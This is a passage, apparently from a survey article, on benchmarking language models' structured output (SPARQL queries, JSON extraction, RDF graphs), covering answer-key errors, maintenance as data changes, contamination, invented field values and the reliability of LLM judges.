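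3. Once there is enough material, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answer, the triples that support the answer, and a SPARQL query.
4. The program runs the query on Wikidata and accepts the item if the result equals the answer.
5. If they differ, GPT-4o-mini revises the query up to three times. If they still differ, the program discards the item.

An example in the instructions for GPT-4.1 asks which nominee for the Nobel Peace Prize also founded the International Volapük Academy, an institution for an artificial language. With readable names in place of Wikidata's numbers, a query for it could be:

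```sparql
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person :nominatedFor :nobelPeacePrize .
  :volapukAcademy :foundedBy ?person .
}
```

The query returns Johann Martin Schleyer. If GPT-4.1 had named someone else, or if the academy had a second founder among the nominees, the query result would not match the answer.

KGQAGen produced 15,451 items, of which 10,787 passed the check. The researchers reviewed 300 of these by hand and judged 289 correct (96.3%), a much better rate than in any of the larger sets except FreeBaseQA. They reviewed their own dataset, but used the same procedure as for the others. FreeBaseQA reached 98.7%, mainly because its questions are simple. GPT-4o answered 90% of them without access to a graph, compared with 45% of KGQAGen's questions, so a correct key isn't enough to make a benchmark useful.

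The check compares only the answer with the query result, so a faulty query can pass. If the query above lacked the line about the Nobel Prize, it would still return Schleyer and pass. The repair step makes this more likely, because the program treats the answer as fixed and revises the query until the result matches. This does little harm when a benchmark grades only the answers, but a faulty gold query would cause wrong verdicts if someone used it on another version of the graph. The check also can't detect errors in Wikidata, or a question that means something different from both the query and the answer.

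### Keys for JSON extraction

The evidence for JSON is thinner. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) report that every public benchmark they examined was full of wrong or inconsistent gold records. They work at Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such errors, and they used that software to find them. They describe problems in three datasets but give no error rates, so their findings can't be compared with the 52.8% for BIRD.

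In FIRE, a dataset of financial news and reports, the annotators extracted a type of phrase from some texts but not from equivalent ones. Goh and Mueller found errors and inconsistencies in the answer key for a collection of lease contracts. They also call many of the values obviously wrong in the answer key for a dataset of texts with personal information, such as names and credit card details.

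Even rare errors in the answer key can distort a metric that requires every field in a record to be right. Suppose 1% of the key's values are wrong, the errors are spread at random, and each record has 56 fields. Only about 57% of records (0.99⁵⁶) would have a fully correct key, so a model that extracted everything perfectly would score 99% on fields but only about 57% on whole records.

Goh and Mueller released four datasets with keys they consider more reliable, including repaired versions of FIRE and the personal information set. For FIRE, they removed five categories with unclear boundaries, such as `Action` and `Sector`, and merged two kinds of place into one. These changes make the key more consistent but also make the task easier, because a model no longer has to handle the categories people disagreed on.

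Their results also leave some doubt about one of the new keys. On insurance claims, five models from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro all got between 75% and 77.5% of the fields right. On a second dataset, about data tables, the same models scored between 83% and 96%. The insurance claims may contain fields that are equally hard for all five models, but the scores would also bunch together if the models gave the same reasonable answers and the key disagreed. Someone would have to read the fields that all five missed to find out.

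## What does it cost to scale and maintain such a benchmark?

Benchmark makers have to write the questions and answer key, pay to run the models, repair the questions when the underlying data changes, and replace them once they become too easy for models or appear in training data. Multiple-choice tests have these costs too, but most are higher when the answer is a query or a graph.

### Writing the questions and queries

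A multiple-choice item needs a question, a right answer and some wrong ones, and one short program can grade every item. A SPARQL item needs a question, a graph, a gold query that runs on the graph, and a rule for comparing results. A benchmark that also covers JSON needs a second parser and a second comparison rule. Adding another RDF notation takes less work, because software can convert a graph from one notation to another. LLM-KG-Bench, for instance, has its shortest-path task in four notations.

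Good gold queries take experts a long time. Moya Loustaunau and Hogan (2025), in *QAWiki*, present 526 questions about Wikidata, 518 of them with queries. They wrote nearly all of these by hand over more than two years, or fewer than 22 a month. But they worked on the set only from time to time, and they also wrote every question in Spanish and marked 5,475 places where a question mentions something in Wikidata.

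One of their questions asks which university in Pakistan has the most students. The words "in Pakistan" become this line:

```sparql
?university wdt:P131*/wdt:P17?/wdt:P30? wd:Q843 .
```

`P131` links a place to the region around it, `P17` links it to its country and `P30` to its continent, and `Q843` is Pakistan. The asterisk allows any number of `P131` steps, and the question marks make the other two links optional. Only someone who knows how Wikidata records locations could write this line. But it also works with Islamabad or Asia in place of Pakistan, so a program could make many similar questions by changing the place.

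Templates and crowdworkers produce questions much faster. LC-QuAD 2.0 has about 30,000, but some crowdworkers apparently didn't rephrase the template text. Moya Loustaunau and Hogan cite a question that begins "Where is {disciples} of {Nadia Boulanger}", with the template's brackets still in place.

Queries from templates also tend to be simpler. *CBench* (Orogat, Liu and El-Roby, 2021) analyses the queries in several question sets, two of which the table compares with QAWiki. QALD is a series of handmade sets, and the table combines the first nine, with duplicates removed. LC-QuAD 1.0 is the predecessor of LC-QuAD 2.0.

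| Set | How people made it | Questions | Queries with a filter | With alternatives (UNION) | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD | by hand | 959 | 10.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| QAWiki | by hand | 526 | 10.8% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 | from templates, then reworded | 4,998 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No query in LC-QuAD 1.0 has more than three triple patterns, but the set covers six times as many people, places and other things as QALD and twice as many properties. Orogat and colleagues therefore recommend using both benchmarks.

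Fully automatic methods often favour questions with a single answer, which are easier to check. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) presents GTSQA, a generated set filtered for factual and unambiguous questions. In its test set, 85.9% of questions have only one answer in Wikidata. In QAWiki, where people chose what to ask, 284 of the 526 questions ask for a list or table.

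LLM-KG-Bench limits the writing required by using only five questions from each dataset. Its nine text-to-SPARQL tasks use three sets of questions, 15 in total, because the graph with numeric identifiers has the same questions as the readable one.

### Running the models and the queries

The number of dialogues grows with the number of models, tasks and repetitions. Meyer and colleagues' run with 41 models produced 45,500 dialogues. At the same settings, another open model would add 1,300 dialogues (26 tasks × 50 repetitions), and another task would add 1,750 (20 repetitions for each of 10 models and 50 for each of the other 31). Many dialogues have more than one round, so the number of replies is higher.

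The same 45,500 dialogues would have been enough to ask each model about 1,110 different questions once. That would have reduced the error that comes from the choice of questions, which repetition leaves unchanged. Suppose a model always answers half of all possible questions correctly and always fails on the other half. With n randomly chosen questions, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

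This is 22 percentage points for five questions, no matter how many times the model answers each one, and 1.5 points for 1,110 questions. Repeating questions is still useful for studying how consistent a model is, and five good questions take much less work to write than 1,110.

Published figures for the cost of a whole run are rare. Meyer and colleagues mention spending significant time and money but give no total. Because of hardware limits, they initially included only open models with fewer than 80 billion parameters. The German research centre DFKI ran the open models on its own computers.

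As a rough estimate, suppose a dialogue with a proprietary model uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the provider charges $3 and $15 per million, respectively. Each dialogue then costs 2.4 cents, and the 5,200 dialogues with proprietary models cost about $125. If the models also write 20,000 tokens of reasoning per dialogue, the total rises to nearly $1,700. Either sum would pay for at most a few days of an expert's work.

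The audit of BIRD is one of the few cases with a published cost. Running its AI agent on all 498 questions cost about $220, not counting the experts' time.

Queries also need a database to run on. LLM-KG-Bench's 29-triple graph is easy to host, but a copy of Wikidata needs a powerful server and someone to maintain it. Badly written queries can also keep a database busy for a long time. Fitch (2026), in *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, had ten models write queries for 1,000 questions about computer science publications. Two of the models had high failure rates because so many of their queries timed out, and their runs covered only 593 and 730 of the questions. Multiple-choice grading avoids this problem because wrong answers take no longer to check than right ones.

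### When the data changes

After someone writes a gold query for a knowledge graph, both the graph and SPARQL can change. If Anna hires Mia, the query still works and returns a new, correct answer. If the graph's maintainers rename `:manages` to `:leads`, the query returns nothing. A change in SPARQL can make the query ungrammatical.

All three have happened to real benchmarks. Orogat and colleagues found queries that no longer returned anything because DBpedia's ontology had changed, and queries in early versions of QALD that were no longer valid SPARQL. DBpedia also once had two properties for membership in an airline alliance, `dbo:alliance` and `dbo:Alliance`. Airlines could use either, so a query for the members of SkyTeam had to include both. DBpedia's maintainers later removed `dbo:Alliance`, so a query that used only that property would now return nothing.

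CBench, the software by Orogat and colleagues, refreshes a benchmark's answers by rerunning the stored gold queries. This works if only the facts have changed, but if the vocabulary has changed, someone has to rewrite the queries. Some benchmarks store answers without queries, so they can't be refreshed this way.

The history of QALD suggests how much maintenance such a benchmark can need. Of the 408 questions in QALD-9, 402 come from earlier versions, and 231 of those have a different query than before. Some of the new queries may correct mistakes or make improvements rather than respond to changes in DBpedia.

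Without such revisions, many of the gold queries in LC-QuAD 2.0, whose 6,046 test questions date from 2019, stopped working on the current Wikidata. *Modern Baselines for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (Banerjee, Nair and colleagues, 2022) reports that the copy of Wikidata the dataset's creators had used was also no longer online. Banerjee and colleagues therefore set up their own database with a copy from 13 October 2021, but only 4,211 of the test questions' gold queries, about 70%, gave a valid response there.

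They used only those 4,211 questions, which is sensible but changes the test. A system that answers 90% of the working questions correctly scores 90% on the reduced set, but only 0.9 × 4,211 / 6,046 ≈ 63% on the full set if the broken questions count as wrong. A researcher could truthfully report either score as a result on LC-QuAD 2.0.

This makes published scores hard to compare. Banerjee and colleagues report an F1 of 0.92 for T5-small on the reduced set, with the correct identifiers in the prompt. In *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), Mohr, Dujany and Freitas list all 6,046 questions as their test set, run queries on the live Wikidata, and report an F1 of 0.68 without supplying the identifiers. Because the two results come from different questions, data and prompts, they don't show that T5-small, a small model from 2019, is better than the second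 system, which is built on GPT-5.5.

### Frozen copies and live data

Benchmark makers can avoid most of these problems by freezing a copy of the graph and running every query on it. They can also use the live graph and rerun the gold query at each test, or run only the model's query on live data and compare the result with an old stored answer. The same model can get different scores under these methods.

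Suppose the frozen graph says that Anna manages only Paul. The model knows the vocabulary of the graph it is querying and always writes a correct query. These are its F1 scores after two possible changes to the live graph:

| Change in the live graph | Both queries on the frozen copy | Both queries on live data | Model's query live, stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna also manages Mia | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
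| `:manages` becomes `:leads` | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A frozen copy gives the right score in both cases and lets others repeat the test years later, but somebody has to store it and publish it with clear instructions. Its answers also become outdated. This matters little if the model's query fetches the answers from the copy, but a model that answers from memory may give a newer fact and be marked wrong.

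Live data suits a company that wants to know whether its service works today. *Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (2025) describes Chronos, a program that evaluates a question-answering service and its knowledge graph together. Chronos repeats the same set of queries every month and identifies which facts have changed since the last update. It also lists the relations that most often led to wrong answers, to help developers tell whether the system or the data caused a drop in the score.

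Research comparisons need more stable data. Moya Loustaunau and Hogan ran their queries on the live Wikidata within a short period so that all their results would reflect roughly the same data. Someone who tests another model a year later has to rerun the old queries before adding its score to the same table.

Mohr and colleagues ran the models' queries for one benchmark, QALD-10, on the live Wikidata and scored the results twice, once against the published answers and once against fresh results from the gold queries. Their main comparison uses the published answers, so a correct query can lose points because a fact has changed. Neither result is fully repeatable, because they did not record exactly when they used the live service. They also found that their version of another benchmark, QALD-9-Plus, had 93 questions, while the current release has 150, and they couldn't establish why.

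GTSQA comes with both a fixed graph from a 2015 copy of Wikidata and the SPARQL queries for fetching current data. A team could publish a new fixed version each year and keep the old ones for comparison.

### The repair of DBLP-QuAD

A frozen copy doesn't help much if the gold query itself has no definite answer. DBLP is a computer science bibliography that is also available as a knowledge graph. DBLP-QuAD 2.0 took 5,000 queries from its logs and used an 8-billion-parameter language model to write a question for each. This saved a lot of work, but people who query a database often just want to see a few rows. Of the 1,000 test queries, 998 limit the number of rows, nearly always to ten, and 723 don't specify an order. Without a specified order, the database may return any ten matching rows, and rearranging the lines of the query may change which ten it returns.

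Suppose a conference has 200 papers and the gold query returns ten of them. A model that correctly lists all 200 has a recall of 1 but a precision of 10/200 = 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10. If the model's query also returns ten papers and both queries select them at random, the two lists share half a paper on average and the expected F1 is 0.05.

Fitch tested a system that puts the graph's ontology into the prompt and has the model Qwen3.6-27B write the query in one attempt. The system used either DBLP's own ontology or a clearer one that Fitch wrote. "Match" is the share of questions whose results contain all the gold rows, with extra rows allowed. F1 follows the SPINACH rule, which penalises extra rows. Version 2.1 has the same questions and queries as 2.0, but Fitch ran the gold queries only once and stored the results.

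| Version | Ontology | Match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | DBLP's own | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| 2.0 | Fitch's | 52.9% | 17.5% |
| 2.1 | Fitch's | 57.6% | 17.3% |
| 3.1 | DBLP's own | 74.9% | 62.3% |
| 3.1 | Fitch's | 89.9% | 79.0% |

On version 2.0, the clearer ontology raised the share of matches but lowered F1. Fitch attributes the drop to the better queries returning more complete answers, which included more rows outside the ten arbitrarily selected gold rows. Anyone who chose between the two ontologies by F1 would have picked the worse one. Storing the gold results made them consistent between runs, but they were still an arbitrary selection, so F1 hardly changed.

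For version 3.1, Fitch removed the limit from 954 queries and narrowed 305 queries, for example to a single year, to keep the results short enough. The other 44 queries with a limit return a ranking, such as the ten most productive authors, and now sort their results suitably. Fitch also replaced 122 queries that only returned an identifier or text from the question, and corrected others that used the wrong property, such as one that covered editors as well as authors.

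Claude also rewrote all the questions to state more clearly what the gold query returns, and a second pass added missing details to 547 of them. The text of 266 questions now includes the identifier of the person or thing it refers to, so the model no longer has to work out which of several authors with the same name is meant.

F1 for the same system rose from 17.5% to 79.0%. Fitch attributes most of this gain to gold queries with definite results but did not test the repairs separately. Matches also rose, from 57.6% to 89.9%. Extra rows don't affect this measure, so the row limits should have distorted it much less than F1, and its rise suggests that the other repairs also mattered a great deal. Clearer questions and ready-made identifiers make the test both fairer and easier.

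Fitch also repaired the benchmark before testing his own system on it. He based the repairs on what each gold query was meant to return and logged every change. The clearer ontology had an advantage of 9.9 points in matches before the repairs and 15.0 afterwards, so the repairs did not create the advantage. Testing other researchers' systems on both versions would show whether the repairs favour Fitch's approach.

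The benchmark will still need some upkeep. In version 2.0, 211 questions need citation data, but the instructions pointed to a download that didn't include it. Fitch plans to publish scripts that rebuild the right graph from archived files. Another 28 queries fetch data from other organisations' live servers, so their results can still change or disappear.

### When the questions wear out

Even if nothing in the data changes, a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. About a quarter of the models tested by Meyer and colleagues were nearly perfect on the SPARQL tasks. The two best models both scored 0.94 and the third scored 0.93, with standard deviations of about 0.2. To detect a real difference of 0.01 at the usual threshold, each model would need roughly

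8 × (0.2 / 0.01)² = 3,200

independent scores. Harder questions would separate the models at a much lower running cost, but someone has to write them.

Scores can also rise because the questions or their answers are in the training data. Moya Loustaunau and Hogan point out that QAWiki and SPINACH are both on the web, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them. GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff is October 2023, before SPINACH appeared, but SPINACH's queries come from an older public forum, so a model may have been trained on the gold queries before the benchmark existed.

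If a benchmark uses a well-known graph, a model can benefit from what it learned about the graph in training, even if it has never seen the benchmark. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) tested models with the question alone, with added information about the graph, and with the same kind of information anonymised. According to Fitch's summary, models wrote real Wikidata identifiers even when the prompt had masked them. The models must have remembered these identifiers from training.

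This is legitimate, and useful to somebody who wants to query Wikidata. But it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a company's private graph, whose identifiers the model has never seen. LLM-KG-Bench's organisational graph with numeric identifiers is a better test of that ability, because the model has to take the identifiers from the prompt.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They found that most models had overfitted to a small set of these instructions from existing benchmarks and did not generalise well to new ones. A benchmark that uses the same few JSON schemas for years could have the same problem.

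LLM-KG-Bench can store its tasks in encrypted files, so that programs collecting training data from the web don't pick up readable questions. This takes little effort and prevents some accidental leaks. But the software has to decrypt a question before sending it to a model, so the company that runs the model receives it as plain text. Meyer and colleagues also publish the full dialogues so that others can check and reuse them. They want the benchmark and its results to remain open, and acknowledge that they therefore can't guarantee that no model has trained on the material.

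Fresh questions offer better protection. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) generates them from the differences between two copies of Wikidata. A program finds new or changed triples, turns them into questions, and uses SPARQL to check that each question has exactly one answer in the newer copy. For example, if Anna became Paul's manager between the two copies, the question could be "Who manages Paul?" A model whose training ended before the change can't have memorised the answer.

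The method needs no annotators, so its makers can repeat it at any time. But each new set contains different questions, so a higher score may mean that the questions are easier. To compare old and new models fairly, researchers have to run both on the same set, which adds to the running costs. Requiring a single answer also excludes questions that ask for lists. New facts usually use existing Wikidata properties, so a model that writes SPARQL can still benefit from having memorised Wikidata's identifiers.

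LLM-KG-Bench stores the models' answers, so Meyer and colleagues can fix the grading or add a new model without rerunning the 41 models already tested. But if the questions have leaked or become too easy, the models have to answer new ones.

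## Which errors lie outside what these checks can see?

A model can pass a benchmark with outputs that nobody should use, even when the questions are fresh, the answer key is correct, and the parser and comparison rule work as intended. The benchmark misses some errors because it has no records that would provoke them. It misses others because comparing an output with a gold answer doesn't measure the property that matters.

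### Values the source doesn't contain

A firm's schema for employee records might require a birth date:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name":       { "type": "string" },
    "birth_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
  },
  "required": ["name", "birth_date"]
}
```

The fact sheet gives Paul Lindt's age as 41 but doesn't mention his birth date. The model writes:

```json
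{ "name": "Paul Lindt", "birth_date": "1985-03-14" }
```

Paul's record parses, fits the schema and looks plausible, but the model made up the day and month. If a program enforces the schema, the model has no valid way to show that the date is missing. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to the company's version of constrained decoding, promises that the model won't omit a required key, so the model has little choice here but to invent a date.

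The firm can fix the schema by allowing either a date or `null`. *Optional vs null*, by dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, recommends allowing `null` for a field such as a middle name, which should always appear in the record even if the source doesn't give one. A nickname field can be optional. Because a model can write `null` without looking for the value, dottxt overstates what a `null` shows when it says that the model looked and didn't find one.

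Models also invent values when they could leave a field blank. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) had four models transcribe 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics into JSON, three times each. Annotators had marked each field as clear, hard to read, or not on the page.

| Model | Absent fields it filled in | Hard-to-read fields it attempted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 77.8% |
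| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 80.1% |

The two models that attempted the most hard fields also filled in the most fields that had no answer. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if some models guess more readily than others. A benchmark in which every field has an answer would reward guessing and miss the errors it causes when a field should be left blank.

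An output value can be correct even if it doesn't appear in the source. Prescriptions usually give only a drug's brand name, but the schema in RxScribe Bench also includes the active ingredient, which the model has to supply from its training. Somil and colleagues therefore count an ingredient as invented only if it is wrong. Wrong ingredients were more common than invented drugs.

Several other benchmarks include records with missing values. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, prompts models to return `null` for missing fields. The ExtractBench by Ferguson and colleagues distinguishes omissions, where the model leaves out a value that the gold record has, from hallucinations, where the model gives a value but the gold record has `null`. The other ExtractBench, by Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex, gives credit for a correct `null` and marks an invented value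 as wrong.

Counting correct blanks as matches can hide how well a model extracts the values that are present. Suppose 100 of 1,000 fact sheets give a birth date. A model that always writes `null` is right on 90% of the records. Another model finds all 100 dates but invents 90 more, so it is right on 91%. F1 over the dates is 0 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, which has a precision of 100/190 and a recall of 1. *Bundesrecht* (2026), a resource for references to German statutes, reports both kinds of score. One field has only 29 annotated values, so most of its very high match rate comes from rows where the annotation and the output are both empty.

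A grader can also check where on the page each value came from, since an invented date has no source there. When Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex scored this, the best system, their own, had an F1 of 84.9% for giving a correct value with the right page, but only 46.4% for also marking the right words. The general models and coding agents returned no locations. Strict evidence rules can also remove correctly extracted values. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026), a verification step deleted many such values, mainly ones that the document didn't state in a single continuous passage.

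### Faithful copies of a wrong source

Suppose the fact sheet lists Paul's age as 41, but he is really 43. A grader would mark 41 correct and 43 wrong. This is reasonable for a test of extraction, but the firm still ends up with the wrong age in its database. Similarly, a correct query returns wrong answers if the data it retrieves from the graph is wrong.

A schema can make part of this problem testable. In RxScribe Bench, the medicine table has one column for the drug's name as written and another for a corrected reading, so a model can record both a misspelling and its correction, and the grader can score both. This requires annotators who know the right name. It wouldn't work for Paul's age, because annotators couldn't tell from the fact sheet that he is 43.

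### Graphs with more than one good design

LLM-KG-Bench's prompt for fact extraction prescribes the properties, so one gold graph is enough. If the model has to design the graph itself, it could express Anna's relationship to Paul in any of these ways:

```turtle
:anna :manages :paul .

:paul :hasManager :anna .

:job7 :employee :paul ; :manager :anna .
```

The last version takes more triples, but it leaves room for a start date. A model could also write this:

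```turtle
:paul :hasManager "Anna Weber" .
```

The triple is valid and true, but its object is a piece of text, so a query can't follow it to Anna's own city or manager. If the gold graph uses `:manages`, a comparison of triples gives an F1 of 0 to both this answer and the two other good designs.

SHACL, the language for stating conditions on RDF graphs, can catch this mistake without a gold graph. The following rule, shown without its prefix lines, requires that a person's manager is also a person:

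```turtle
:PersonShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :Person ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :hasManager ; sh:class :Person ] .
```

If Paul is a `:Person` in the graph, a SHACL validator reports an error when his manager is `"Anna Weber"`, because a piece of text can't be a person. It also reports an error when his manager is `:leipzig` and Leipzig isn't a `:Person` in the graph.

The rule accepts a graph in which Paul is Anna's manager, since both are people. If the model doesn't state that Paul is a `:Person`, the rule doesn't apply to him, and `"Anna Weber"` passes. The same text would pass under another property, such as `:boss`. The firm could forbid all properties that its rules don't list, but the validator would then also reject the good design with `:manages`.

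SHACL therefore works best once someone has chosen a design or a short list of acceptable ones. Writing the rules takes care, and *NL2SHACL-Bench* found that models often write valid SHACL with the wrong condition. Meyer and colleagues would like to add SHACL to LLM-KG-Bench.

### Free text inside a field

A medical record may have an allergy field that accepts any text. Suppose the gold record says "Patient is not allergic to penicillin" and the model leaves out "not". The schema accepts both versions. RxScribe Bench compares such fields by edit distance, the number of characters one has to change, relative to the length of the text. Leaving out "not" and a space removes four of the gold text's 37 characters, so the wrong answer scores 1 − 4/37 ≈ 0.89. "No penicillin allergy" is correct but 16 characters shorter than the gold text, so it can't score more than 0.57.

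Splitting the text into fields avoids some of these errors. If one field holds the substance and another records whether the patient is allergic, the missing "not" becomes a wrong value that any grader can detect. Somil and colleagues give no partial credit for near misses in the medicine table, where a small misreading can be dangerous. Neither solution works for a summary or an explanation, which has to be text and can be worded correctly in many ways.

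### Slow and unsafe queries

This query finds the people Anna manages:

```sparql
SELECT DISTINCT ?person
WHERE { :anna :manages ?person . ?x ?y ?z . }
```

The second pattern matches every triple in the graph and doesn't change the result. This query is equivalent to the gold query on every graph, unlike the queries that pass because of a coincidence in the data. But unless the database optimises the pattern away, it combines each of Anna's employees with every triple and then removes the duplicates. The delay would be unnoticeable with 29 triples, but the query might never finish with a billion.

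A query can also return the right rows and do something else as well. In the database PostgreSQL, this one lists the staff in Leipzig:

```sql
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE city = 'Leipzig' FOR UPDATE;
```

The last two words lock the rows, so other programs can't change them until the transaction ends. Comparing results doesn't reveal this.

Comparing results doesn't test for either problem, but formal tests exist for both. A benchmark can run the queries on a realistically large database with a time limit, using a read-only account. PostgreSQL would then reject the second query, because locking rows this way requires permission to change them.

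### When the model should have asked

WebQSP includes the question "What does George Wilson do for a living?" Zhang and colleagues, who audited WebQSP and built KGQAGen, point out that the name belongs to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, and several athletes. A sensible assistant would ask which one the user means, but a benchmark with a single gold answer marks that reply wrong.

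In LLM-KG-Bench, a reply that asks a clarifying question has no code block, so the program would prompt the model to correct its format. A model that guesses has some chance of a point. A benchmark could instead define a valid way to ask, such as a JSON record with a `question` field, and mark the unclear requests in the answer key. It would also need many clear requests, so that a model couldn't score well by always asking. BIRD's team has announced a test of this kind.

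### Letting a language model judge

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can consider wording, modelling and unclear requests without a separate rule for each. Regino, Zagatti and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Semantic Evaluation of RDF Triples*, tested how well such judges agree with people. They used 300 Portuguese sentences about products in Brazilian online shops, each paired with a triple that another system had extracted from it. One triple, extracted from a sentence about a set of pictures available in a larger size on request, links the set to "larger size" through "available".

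Regino and colleagues used 12 judges from three model families, each in two sizes and with two prompts, one of which included two rated examples. The judges rated the subject, predicate (the property), object and whole triple from 1 to 5. Ten people with experience of knowledge graphs each rated 30 of the triples. The table shows the rank correlation between the judges' ratings and the people's ratings.

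| Part rated | Lowest of the 12 judges | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Predicate | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Object | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole triple | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Even the best judge's judgements of predicates agreed only weakly with people's, and the choice of predicate is central to modelling a graph well. Including the two examples in the prompt raised the smallest Qwen model's correlation on whole triples from 0.06 to 0.43.

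These correlations may understate how good the judges were. People gave an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, so most triples must have had similar ratings, and the correlation depends heavily on the few bad ones. Each triple also had only one human rating, so the study couldn't measure how well two people agree. The judges were mostly open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are weak by late 2026 standards.

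Regino and colleagues also had a much larger model, DeepSeek R1, rate the judges' explanations. Its average ratings for clarity and coherence were all between 4.2 and 4.9 out of 5, although the judges often disagreed with people. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a verdict is right.

Judges do better on narrower tasks. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to reconsider only the answers that exact match had rejected, such as "Australian dollar" where the answer key has "AUD". This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the KGQAGen questions from 47.4% to 57.0%. The same check raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 82.5% to 84.9% when that model received the supporting triples with each question, probably because it could copy the names from the triples.

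Like any looser rule, a judge used this way only adds passes, so its own mistakes all raise the score. Suppose 530 of 1,000 answers are right, and exact match accepts 470 of those. The judge accepts the other 60 right answers, but also 8% of the 470 wrong ones, or about 38. The score is then 56.8% instead of the true 53%, and more than a third of the gain over exact match's 47% comes from wrong answers.

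### How reliable are judges in 2026?

The closest measurements from 2026 are for other tasks, so they show how judges can fail but not how often they fail on RDF or JSON. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares eight judges using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The best judge scored 0.75 on one dataset, where people scored 0.92, and 0.62 on another, where people scored 0.56. Even the more accurate judges sometimes changed their verdict when two answers swapped places.

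A judge's verdict is often structured output too, and can have the same kinds of errors as the outputs it grades. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one judge returned valid JSON in at least 99.99% of 486,620 calls on cybersecurity questions. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), some judges returned broken JSON or valid JSON with empty fields, depending on the language and the prompt. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge in one test because the model's score frequently didn't match its reasoning, so a valid verdict could still record the wrong grade.

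If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the average score. Suppose it accepts a share t of the right outputs and a share f of the wrong ones. If it accepts a share s of all outputs, the share that is really right is

a = (s − f) / (t − f)

With s = 0.60, t = 0.95 and f = 0.20, this is 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53. The correction doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. People have to grade a sample to estimate t and f, and the estimates may not hold for a new model whose errors are harder to spot. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in a more elaborate estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs.

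### Fixed scores with flagged cases

Benchmark makers disagree about whether to use LLM judges in scoring. In Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark, the schema specifies a scoring method for each field, such as exact match for an identifier and an LLM judge for free text. An expert can add instructions, for example to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as the same. An LLM judge also matches items between two lists, so one wrong pairing can affect every field of an item. Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex use no judge and pair list items with an algorithm that minimises mismatches.

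Fixed rules give the same score every time, while a judge's verdicts can change when its provider updates the model. Rules can also accept more than one wording. Somil and colleagues list the accepted names of each active ingredient in the answer key, so a synonym passes without a judge. The list has to be compiled in advance and covers only the names that somebody thought of, but anyone can inspect it.

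Meyer and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they haven't tested, in which the score stays deterministic and a language model checks the results for details the grader may have missed. The model would only flag cases for people to inspect. If it flagged 2% of the 45,500 dialogues in their large run, people would have 910 cases to read, which would take about 45 hours at three minutes each.

In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a judge gives the scores, fixed rules select suspicious passes, and a second judge resets those it finds unsupported to zero. This procedure found 143 unsupported passes, many of them cases where the first judge had mistaken plausible text for completed work. It is cheaper than human review, but the final score still depends on a model, and the procedure doesn't look for correct answers that the first judge wrongly failed.

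Under Meyer and colleagues' approach, a confirmed mistake would lead to a change in the grader or the answer key, and the program could then regrade all the stored answers. For a slow query, the change might be a time limit on every query. Scores would change only when the rules changed. Somil and colleagues already store the rule version with each result and never combine results from different versions.

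The flagging model will also miss errors. The AI reviewer of BIRD's training questions found only about a quarter of the errors that people had flagged. So the reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged cases. If they read 300 and find no errors, the error rate among the unflagged cases is probably below 1%.
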